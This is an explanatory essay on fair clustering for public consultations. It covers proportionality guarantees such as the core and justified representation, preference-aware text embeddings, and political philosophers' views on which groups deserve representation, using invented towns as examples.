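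An earlier version of Greedy Capture, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2019, suits cases where people care only about the distance to their cluster's centre. Its balls grow around possible centres and keep growing after they have captured enough people, since a newcomer doesn't move the centre. In the example, a centre at 0 would first capture the five people there, then the four at 1 and finally the person at 100. The last five would all be closer to a centre at 1, though the person at 100 would be only one point closer. The algorithm guarantees only an approximate core, in which no large enough group can cut every member's distance by a factor of more than about 2.4.

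*Fully justified representation* is weaker than the core. Under it, a group has grounds to object only if its worst-off member in the new cluster would be better off than its best-off member is now. Caragiannis and colleagues compare the two conditions for three ways of measuring a person's dissatisfaction, or loss. A factor of 2 means that no qualifying group can more than halve the relevant loss.

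| What people care about | Core | Fully justified representation |
|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | No finite factor is always possible | Always possible exactly |
| Average distance to companions | Greedy Capture guarantees 2 × ⌈n/k⌉ − 3 | Always possible exactly; Greedy Capture guarantees 4 |
| Distance to the farthest companion | Greedy Capture guarantees 2 | Always possible exactly; Greedy Capture guarantees 2 |

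Here ⌈n/k⌉ is n/k rounded up. For the invented town with two clusters, the factor for average distance is 97, which offers hardly any protection. The factor of 2 in the last row is more useful and has a short proof. In any group that wants to leave, some member was captured first, by a ball of some radius R. Everyone in that ball is at most 2R away from this member. But the group must also contain someone at least R away from this member, or the algorithm would have captured a tighter cluster first. Leaving can therefore at best halve this member's distance to their farthest companion.

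Sometimes no clustering is in the core, because preferences can be cyclic. In one example from Caragiannis and colleagues, four people must form two clusters. A wants to be alone with B, B with C, and C with A, and nobody wants to be with D. However the four are divided, some pair would rather leave and form their own cluster.

They compared Greedy Capture with k-means and k-medoids on census records, medical records of people with diabetes and measurements of iris flowers. The standard methods were considerably less fair by both conditions, while Greedy Capture came close to satisfying fully justified representation exactly. Greedy Capture scored less than twice as badly on the objectives the standard methods optimize. But none of these datasets records political preferences, and the comparison relies on the assumption that people want to be grouped with others of similar age, income or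 health. The result also depends on what people care about. Chen and colleagues had found that k-means did better than Greedy Capture on the diabetes and iris data when only the distance to a centre mattered.

Caragiannis and colleagues also give a method for estimating how badly an existing clustering violates fully justified representation. The estimate is accurate to within a factor of 4 when each person's loss is their average distance to the members of their cluster, and a factor of 2 when it is their distance to the farthest member. An organiser could keep a familiar clustering method and use this audit to look for a large group whose members would be better off in a cluster of their own.

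Cookson, Shah and Yu (2026), in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*, consider people who care about both their cluster's centre and its other members. Their example is a class project, where students care about their group's topic and who else is in the group. A consultation would have a similar problem if it used the same clusters to choose representative statements and to seat people at tables.

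Some cases provably have no clustering that approximates the core for both concerns separately, however loosely. But if each person's loss is the sum of the two distances, a clustering within a factor of 3 of the core always exists. A fast algorithm achieves a factor of about 6.5. It first forms tight clusters, then lets people move to a better one if they don't make its original members much worse off.

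On the same three kinds of data, Cookson and colleagues found that their algorithms came close to satisfying both conditions and were fairer than k-means, though they scored slightly worse on the usual measures. The guarantees therefore seem achievable in practice, but they don't determine which groups qualify.

### How the number of places sets the threshold

The ten members of the town's bloc C deserve a place on a slate of ten, because 100 participants divided by ten places is ten people per place. On a slate of nine, they would need 11.1 people to be guaranteed a place. Even on a slate of ten, they would lose the guarantee if one more resident from another bloc took part. The organiser still decides whether C counts, by choosing the length of the slate and how many people to recruit.

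The same applies to clusters. With k=3, k-means finds the town's three blocs exactly if nobody votes against their bloc. Greedy Capture for companions builds clusters of 34 where it can, so it groups 34 members of A, then 34 of B, and puts the remaining 16 from A and 6 from B together with all 10 from C. No group of 34 could object, but C loses the separate cluster that k-means gave it.

With k=10, Greedy Capture produces five clusters from A, four from B and one from C, each with ten people who agree completely. If every cluster had one vote, each bloc would have votes in exact proportion to its size, instead of C's ten people having as much weight as B's forty or A's fifty.

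Caragiannis and colleagues suggest letting the data determine k, but think this would be difficult because the guarantees seem to require a fixed k to define which groups may object. Having to fix k is less troubling here than in ordinary clustering, because its effect is easy to explain. If a slate has ten places, a tenth of participants deserve one, and people can debate that rule before they vote. A longer slate never raises the threshold, and a group's claim doesn't depend on how many clusters the software finds elsewhere, as it could in Michigan. An organised campaign can still weaken the claim by increasing the number of participants.

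The guarantee is much less useful for a single decision. When k is 1, the threshold is everyone, so the guarantee protects only a unanimous public. C could earn a place for its views on a list, but that would not let it stop the council from postponing the library's ramp.

### How the questions determine who agrees

Justified representation for slates uses no measure of distance, so duplicate statements and rescaled columns can't change which groups qualify. But people can agree only on statements that somebody has written. A person also counts as represented if they approve any statement on the slate, whatever it is about, so a single statement that everyone approves satisfies justified representation for every group. In their Polis experiments, Halpern and colleagues removed comments that more than 60% of participants approved, because nearly universal comments made the guarantees trivial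 to satisfy.

The same weakness affects C when the slate covers both transport and access. Suppose participants have written plenty of statements on each side of both subjects, and the consultation uses the harmonic score to choose ten. The highest-scoring slate has eight statements about access that A and B approve and two about transport that A and C approve. C's members count as represented because they approve the two transport statements, even though all eight access statements express a view they reject.

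The calculation is correct. Any transport statement that A and C both like has all of C's supporters plus fifty more, so it always adds more to the score than a statement that only C likes. The score counts approvals but ignores disagreement. If the organisers asked for a separate slate about access, the same rule would give C one place in ten, but someone would first have to decide that access needed its own slate.

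Clustering guarantees also depend on how distance is measured. This matters even more when participants write freely and software compares their texts, usually through embeddings, instead of their votes. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, May 2026) showed that distances between embedded texts often reflect wording more than opinion. A comment that the library is accessible and a comment that it isn't may be close together because both mention lifts and wheelchairs.

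Their argument divides each embedding into a part that carries the writer's stance and a part that carries everything else, such as wording and style. The standard measure, cosine similarity, adds the two parts with equal weight. When it compares a statement that a person prefers with one that the person likes less, the preferred statement's lead is

lead in similarity = lead in stance + lead in wording.

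Only similarity in stance reflects what the person wants. In ordinary discussions it often occurs alongside similarity in wording, because people who share an opinion often share a vocabulary. Measured similarity then predicts agreement partly because of shared wording, and the prediction fails when an opponent uses familiar words.

To separate opinion from wording, Blair and colleagues had a language model write two versions of participants' texts, one that kept the opinion but changed the wording and one that kept most of the wording but reversed the opinion. In one example, a participant argued that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A standard embedding rated this text as more similar to the reversed version, which says it should be illegal (0.87), than to a paraphrase that calls for secular laws (0.82).

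They tested several embeddings on 875 such sets of three texts and on 11 real deliberation datasets, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. The table shows how often each embedding placed the preferred statement closer to the person's own text. Guessing would give 50%.

| Embedding | Real preferences, before training | Real preferences, after training | Rewritten texts, before training | Rewritten texts, after training |
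|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Before training, three of the four embeddings did far worse than guessing on the rewritten texts, because the shared wording biased them towards the wrong answer. The training used similar sets of three, based on 2,000 other political and social issues. To explain why this should help, Blair and colleagues prove that if wording favours the wrong statement on average once the stances are fixed, any smaller weight on wording, down to zero, gives a lower expected training error than equal weighting. They stopped the training early because too much would teach the embedding to treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement.

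The gains on real preferences are much smaller than those on the rewritten texts. Even the best trained embedding gets almost a third of real comparisons wrong. This suggests that confusing wording with stance is only part of what makes opinions hard to predict from text.

Training on votes about the topic itself helped more. Blair and colleagues left the sentence-T5-XL embedding unchanged and used participants' votes to learn which 20 directions in it mattered for each discussion. Accuracy rose to 77.6% on real preferences and 81.1% on the rewritten texts. This method needed only about 50 comparisons to outperform the generally trained version. A platform could ask people to vote on a modest number of statements and use the text to predict some of their other votes.

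However, those votes have to cover the disagreement that matters. If they are mostly about buses, the software is unlikely to keep a direction that separates C from A, and a fair clustering algorithm would then treat the two blocs as one cohesive group. Blair and colleagues recommend such embeddings for understanding a discussion and showing a range of views, but advise against using them for binding decisions.

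## Which clusters deserve a say: the ethical positions

A proportionality guarantee applies regardless of why people agree. Some political philosophers think the reasons matter, since people can answer alike by coincidence. Others deny that groups have claims at all.

A second invented town helps to separate these views. Its hundred residents vote exactly as the first town's did on the 8 / 2 questionnaire, but the last two statements are about the colour and names of the buses instead of access for disabled people. Ten residents, bloc D, want yellow buses named after birds, and the other ninety don't. D's members have never met and have nothing else in common, whereas C's ten members in the first town all use wheelchairs. The two preference matrices are identical, so every clustering method treats C and D alike at every value of k. Anyone who thinks C has the better claim needs a reason from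 outside the votes.

### Whether clusters are found or made

*Onset of a conceptual outline map* (2023), a paper on the aims of cluster analysis, distinguishes "finding groups" from "constructing groups". People trying to find groups hope that each cluster's members share something meaningful beyond their recorded data. People constructing groups need clusters for a practical purpose, such as segmenting a firm's customers. An algorithm that separates C has found a group, while one that separates D has only constructed one. But the output is the same in both cases, and the user has to supply the meaning. The paper argues that even someone who thinks people make categories can look for meaningful structure, as long as they acknowledge that assigning meaning is part of constructing the groups.

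In *What are the true clusters?* (2015), the statistician Christian Hennig argues that which clusters are true depends on the context and the aim, so several groupings of the same people can be true for different purposes. But he doesn't accept every grouping, because the world outside the observer's control seems to make some distinctions inevitable. Hennig's *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) adds that the categories people already know need not be the only real ones. Researchers should therefore decide what kind of cluster they want before they choose a method. K-means, for example, suits someone who wants compact clusters but not someone who wants gaps between them.

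Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) reach a similar conclusion about evaluation in *Clustering*. In their view, clustering methods are hard to compare in general mainly because it is difficult to judge a result without knowing why the user wants it and how it will be used.

This is good advice for a laboratory, where the user and the person affected are often the same, but in politics they usually aren't. An organiser who wants a short list of popular statements may find the version that hides C useful, but C's members will disagree. Judging a clustering by its use therefore requires deciding whose use counts. Hennig's demand for openness helps more. An organiser could announce before the vote that the groups must be able to show the dissent of a tenth of the town on any listed subject, then choose the features and k to meet that requirement, so that residents could at least argue about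 it.

### Young: a shared position in society

Iris Marion Young, in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her book *Inclusion and Democracy*, looks for the basis of a group's claim in how people live together. She distinguishes three kinds of collection. An *aggregate* is a set of people whom an outsider classes together by some attribute, as an insurer does with smokers. People set up an *association*, such as a neighbourhood committee, for a purpose. A *social group* emerges from how people treat others and compare themselves with them. For example, before the British began to conquer what is now New Zealand, nobody there thought of themselves as Maori. People there saw themselves as members of dozens or hundreds of groups, and only the contrast with the English made them seem alike, both to themselves and to the English.

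The social groups that matter most for justice are *structural*. Their members occupy similar positions in relations and institutions that shape their opportunities. Young borrows the philosopher Marilyn Frye's comparison of oppression to a birdcage, where the arrangement of the wires, rather than any single wire, explains why the bird can't fly away. People with disabilities have very different bodies, and Young thinks that if they are a social group, it is because tools, buildings and expectations are based on certain physical abilities. By this test, C is a group because of the combination of the library's steps, the high kerbs and the upstairs job interviews. D is an aggregate, because a taste for yellow buses makes no difference to the rest of its members' lives.

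Young (2006), in *Representação política, identidade e minorias*, a translation of the book's next chapter, then distinguishes three things that a representative can represent:

| | What it is | How Young would have it represented | Example from the towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | What someone needs to reach their own goals | Freedom to organise and lobby | A commuter needs an earlier bus |
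| Opinion | Principles, values and priorities that guide judgements about policy | Freedom of speech and association | D thinks the buses should be yellow |
| Perspective | The experience and questions that come with a social position | Special representation if it would otherwise be left out | C knows what it takes to reach the library door |

People can share a perspective without agreeing on a conclusion. In 1992 several aides accused US Senator Robert Packwood of sexual harassment, and many senators were reluctant to hold hearings. Women from both chambers of Congress jointly demanded an investigation. According to Young, these women disagreed about politics and about Packwood's guilt but agreed on how serious the accusations were.

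This creates a problem for clustering, because votes on statements mostly record opinions and interests. Suppose five of C's ten members vote with the majority on both access statements because they would rather the library spent the money on home deliveries. With k=3, the software puts those five in A and leaves the other five as a group. The steps still keep all ten out of the library. Young would not think the disagreement weakens C's claim, whereas the cohesion test in American voting law would count it against C.

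She gives three reasons for special representation. It draws people back into politics after a history of exclusion, it exposes the partiality of a dominant outlook that passes for neutral, and it brings in knowledge that others lack. None of these reasons applies to an opinion merely because few people hold it. She argues that a racist minority may speak freely, but that society owes it no extra help in spreading its views. D's opinion is harmless, but it has no better claim to special treatment than the racist minority's.

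Young also recalls her especially controversial earlier argument that disadvantaged groups should have a veto over policies that affect them most specifically. This veto would let C block the postponement of the ramp but not a bus route. Group-informed consensus is much cruder because it lets any group block any statement.

An organiser who accepted Young's view would start with a list of structural groups and ask people which ones they belonged to. The list would determine the number of groups, k, and the organiser would not shorten it to improve the silhouette score. Clustering would still be useful within each group, where it could reveal disagreements that a single spokesperson might conceal.

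*Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups* (2020) objects that the categories in Young's list are arbitrary and inconsistent, and that she treats some groups as if they had a fixed essence. It prefers Margaret Gilbert's account, which centres on a sense of "we". The charge about essences seems weak, because Young's theory expects group members to disagree. The charge of arbitrariness is stronger, because her definition doesn't say how severe a disadvantage must be or who should judge it. But a sense of "we" would be a poor replacement for deciding which clusters deserve a say, because it could exclude wheelchair users who have never met and include a club of bus enthusiasts.

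### Mansbridge: when a group needs its own people in the room

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, asks when a group needs *descriptive representatives*, people who share its experiences or visible characteristics. She names four situations:

- the group's members mistrust outsiders, so they communicate better with one of their own
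- the group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has fully worked them out or put them into words
- past subordination has led people to doubt that members of the group are able to rule
- past discrimination has left the group with little reason to accept the political system as legitimate.

In the second situation, a person on the committee can raise concerns that the votes didn't capture. For example, even if no statement mentioned the library's steps, a wheelchair user could bring them up when someone suggested moving the entrance. D can't be in this situation because its members share only two opinions, both of which they have already expressed.

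Critics have long asked where such representation would stop. James Morone and Theodore Marmor wrote in 1981 that "Common sense rebels against representing left-handers or redheads." Mansbridge thinks the question is fairly easy to answer. For discussion, an assembly should ideally include at least one person who can speak for each group that might offer relevant new information or insight. It need not include every view in the population. By that standard, left-handers should have a voice when a hospital chooses surgical instruments but not when a council sets parking charges.

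She also distinguishes two kinds of descriptive representation. *Microcosmic* representation selects the whole assembly as a sample of the population, for instance by lottery. *Selective* representation gives particular groups more representatives than the existing system would, and is justified only when something in that system keeps their share below what chance would give them. Clustering can have this effect. On the 8 / 2 questionnaire, C makes up 10% of the voters but is not one of the two recognised groups. A lottery would not reliably fix this on a small panel, because ten people drawn at random from the town would include no wheelchair user about a third of the time.

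The main objection is that people who resemble a group may not act for it. Mansbridge cites Irene Diamond's study of New Hampshire, which had the highest share of women legislators of any state, yet most of those legislators didn't see themselves as acting for women. Carol Swain similarly concluded that more Black members of Congress would not necessarily bring better representation of Black people's tangible interests. Mansbridge accepts the point and judges descriptive representation mainly by whether it advances the group's interests, which is why her "yes" is contingent. In *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023), she still holds that the effort people put into descriptive representation should vary with need.

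No single k would satisfy her test, because the relevant groups change with the decision. Before each decision, the organiser would have to ask whose experience bears on it and choose statements that could bring out that experience. C needs to be represented in the discussion, but it doesn't need as many votes as A.

### The individualist reply

Individualists think only persons can be wronged or have claims, so they reject both Young's and Mansbridge's starting points. *Five Faces of Oppression* (Young, 2014) quotes the philosopher George Sher, who argues that there are as many groups as combinations of people. If racial and sexual groups have claims to equal treatment, he says, it is "mere favoritism" to deny similar claims to the rest. C and D are only two of the about 17 trillion sets of ten people that can be drawn from a town of a hundred.

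Group weights also count a member of C for more than a member of A. An individualist would ask instead what each resident is owed. If everyone has a right to enter a public library, one wheelchair user has as strong a claim to a ramp as ten do, even if that person never filled in the questionnaire. C's protection would then no longer depend on its size, its members' agreement or the number of clusters, which is a considerable advantage over every method in the preceding cases. The argument doesn't extend to preferences such as wanting a yellow bus, because nobody has a comparable right to one.

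Young replies that Black people or women are not arbitrary combinations, since a common history and the way others treat them have helped form their identities. She also argues in *Representação política, identidade e minorias* that every system of representation groups people by some principle and that no such principle is neutral. This is true of electoral districts, but it doesn't justify unequal weights, since districts with equal populations group people and still count them equally.

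Her argument from knowledge is stronger. Someone has to notice that the steps are a problem before anyone can enforce a right, and people who walk up them every day may not notice. Rights also leave many questions open, such as whether the next grant should pay for a ramp at the library or lower kerbs across town. These are good reasons to make sure C is heard, but they don't show that its members should have extra votes.

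Individualists hold that clusters may describe opinion but should carry no weight when votes are counted, which amounts to setting k to 1. Proportional rules also fit this view, because they protect minorities while counting each person once.

### Rehfeld: constituencies that nobody shares by choice

In *The Concept of Constituency*, the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld points out that scholars have written very little about how democracies should divide voters into constituencies. He proposes a thought experiment in which a nation randomly assigns each voter to a permanent constituency whose members are spread across the whole country. In *Legitimate Representation and Institutional Design*, Rehfeld (2009) describes the general aim as constituencies that are permanent, involuntary and heterogeneous.

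Clusters fail on two of these counts, because they put similar people together and can change from one calculation to the next. The instability matters for accountability, since voters can reward or punish a representative only if the people who chose the representative also judge the results. A spokesperson for one of the first four groups in the Uber consultation would soon have had no group to answer to.

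Random assignment would treat C and D alike, and would give neither a constituency of its own. The organiser would need no features, and k would be the number of representatives. Large constituencies would all have almost the same makeup. If a group made up 10% of the country and each constituency had 700,000 people, the group's share would be between 9.8% and 10.2% in practically every constituency. Every representative would have some reason to listen to the group, but the group could be outvoted in every constituency.

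*Two Concepts of Constituency* (2015) argues that Rehfeld conflates two kinds of constituency. An *objective constituency* is a division of citizens into electoral rolls. A *subjective constituency* is a cohesive bloc of voters that forms as candidates and citizens communicate and plan. Assigning citizens to rolls by lottery settles only the objective constituencies, since wheelchair users scattered over many rolls can still organise behind a candidate. The distinction also helps explain why clusters are odd. The software draws up a roll by grouping people whose preferences resemble those of a bloc, although they may never have communicated with each other.

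Suzanne Bloks's *Heterogeneous Electoral Constituencies against Factionalism* offers a newer defence of mixed constituencies as a way to manage conflict. She would build them by stratified random sampling, which divides the population into categories and draws from each. That could guarantee every constituency some wheelchair users, but someone would again have to choose which features define the categories.

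### Saward, Disch and Hacking: groups that representation creates

The positions so far assume that a group either exists or doesn't before anyone speaks for it, which constructivists doubt. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* traces their view back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who held that a people exists only when its sovereign represents it.

Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* treats representation as a series of claims that people make and others accept or reject. A maker claims to an audience that a subject stands for an object. The object is an idea of some people, and the referent is the people themselves. When a consultation report to a council presents five typical statements as representing "Group B", the organisers are the makers, the council is the audience, the statements are the subject and Group B is the object. The referent is the residents whom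 the software put in the cluster.

A claim to speak for a group can help create it. D's members were strangers who shared a taste, but a candidate who promised yellow buses could turn them into a constituency, so Saward would not dismiss D in advance. In *Making Representations*, he says that a claim can gain democratic legitimacy if an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. The test for both clusters is then whether members who know what someone is saying on their behalf agree that it speaks for them.

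A consultation could apply this test by publishing several draft groupings, with different values of k, and asking the people in each group whether they accept its description. The wording would matter a great deal, because C's members might well accept a description of their merged cluster with A that mentioned only transport. The description would also need to tell them that the merged group's support could help to postpone the ramp.

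*Making representations*, a commentary on Saward, raises the main difficulty, which is that if the makers of claims create the objects they claim to represent, it is hard to see what anyone could check the claims against. Lisa Disch, another constructivist, accepts that representatives help to form the preferences they represent. She judges the process by whether it brings out objections from the represented, including objections they have not yet voiced. This standard is useful for consultations because it doesn't let an organiser count silence as consent. It still can't distinguish C from D when the votes come in, whereas Young's approach can, because the steps are there whatever anyone claims.

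In *Kinds of People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2006) calls the people whom scientists classify "moving targets". His London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* explains that investigations interact with people and change them, so the classification no longer fits as it did. He calls this the *looping effect*. His examples include the poor, the obese and geniuses, whom experts study to help, change or emulate them.

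Clusters can loop in the same way, as they may have done in the Uber consultation and on Gitcoin. Resampling can't detect this, because it doesn't show how people react to seeing their groups. An organiser who wants to know whether a group will last could publish the clusters and hold a second vote. If D's members then vote together more often, they may have discovered a common cause or may only be conforming to the group the map put them in. C's members could change their votes too, but they would still need a ramp however they voted.

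### People who do not know they belong

C's members know that they use wheelchairs and can join or start a disability organisation, but D's members don't know that D exists. The software has a list of their names, but unless someone shows them the list, they can't consent to the grouping, object to it or organise around it.

Some philosophers have responded with the idea of *group privacy*. They argue that people whom an algorithm groups together have a collective interest in what others infer about the group and do on its behalf, and that this interest should count alongside each member's own privacy. Critics accept that some groups may have privacy rights as groups, but find an absolute right against such inferences implausible. It is also unclear who could exercise the right for D. Its members would first have to identify one another, which would reveal each person's opinions to nine strangers.

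The legal scholar Sandra Wachter approaches the problem through discrimination law. Wachter's *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) examines how the European Court of Justice decides which characteristics the law protects, and finds that algorithmic groups don't fit easily. She argues that they should have protection anyway, because membership can work like a characteristic that a person can't change. She names five sources of this artificial immutability, most of which are easy to recognise in consultations:

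- Opacity: people can't see how the software sorted them, as on Polis.
- Vagueness: people don't know what they would have to do differently to end up in another group.
- Instability: the criteria shift, as they do when each new batch of votes moves the axes of the map.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: people land in a group without choosing it or noticing.
- Lack of a social concept: everyday language has no name for the group, so its members can't easily describe what they have in common.

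C matches an existing social concept, and European law already protects disabled people from discrimination at work. D has neither a social concept nor legal protection, which makes its members more vulnerable in one respect. If an insurer discovered that people who like yellow buses file more claims, it could charge D's members more without any of them learning why.

Wachter's proposal may be too broad. Algorithms sort everyone into countless groups, and a law that protected all of them equally would give courts little help in deciding which distinctions are wrong. This is a new version of Sher's argument about favouritism. But deserving protection from harm doesn't entitle a group to a share of power. D's members may deserve to know why their premiums rose, and a chance to contest the increase, without deserving a veto over the town's budget.

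If a consultation does give clusters power, her list still supports using a small number of features that people can recognise, fixing the organiser's rule for k in advance, and giving people a way to see and challenge their own placement. Grouping people on 28 of Pew's 30 questions might predict their opinions better than grouping them on three, but few people could say why they had been placed in their group.

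Harmful treatment can also turn an unnoticed cluster into a group of the kind Young describes. Young's example is assimilated Jews in Vichy France, who had no specifically Jewish identity until others marked them as Jews and gave them a particular social status. They then formed an identity and an affinity with one another. If insurers, employers and landlords all began to use the category that contains D, its members would come to share a social position as well as their preferences about buses. Their claim to a say would then rest on how others had treated them, so they would keep it even if those preferences diverged.
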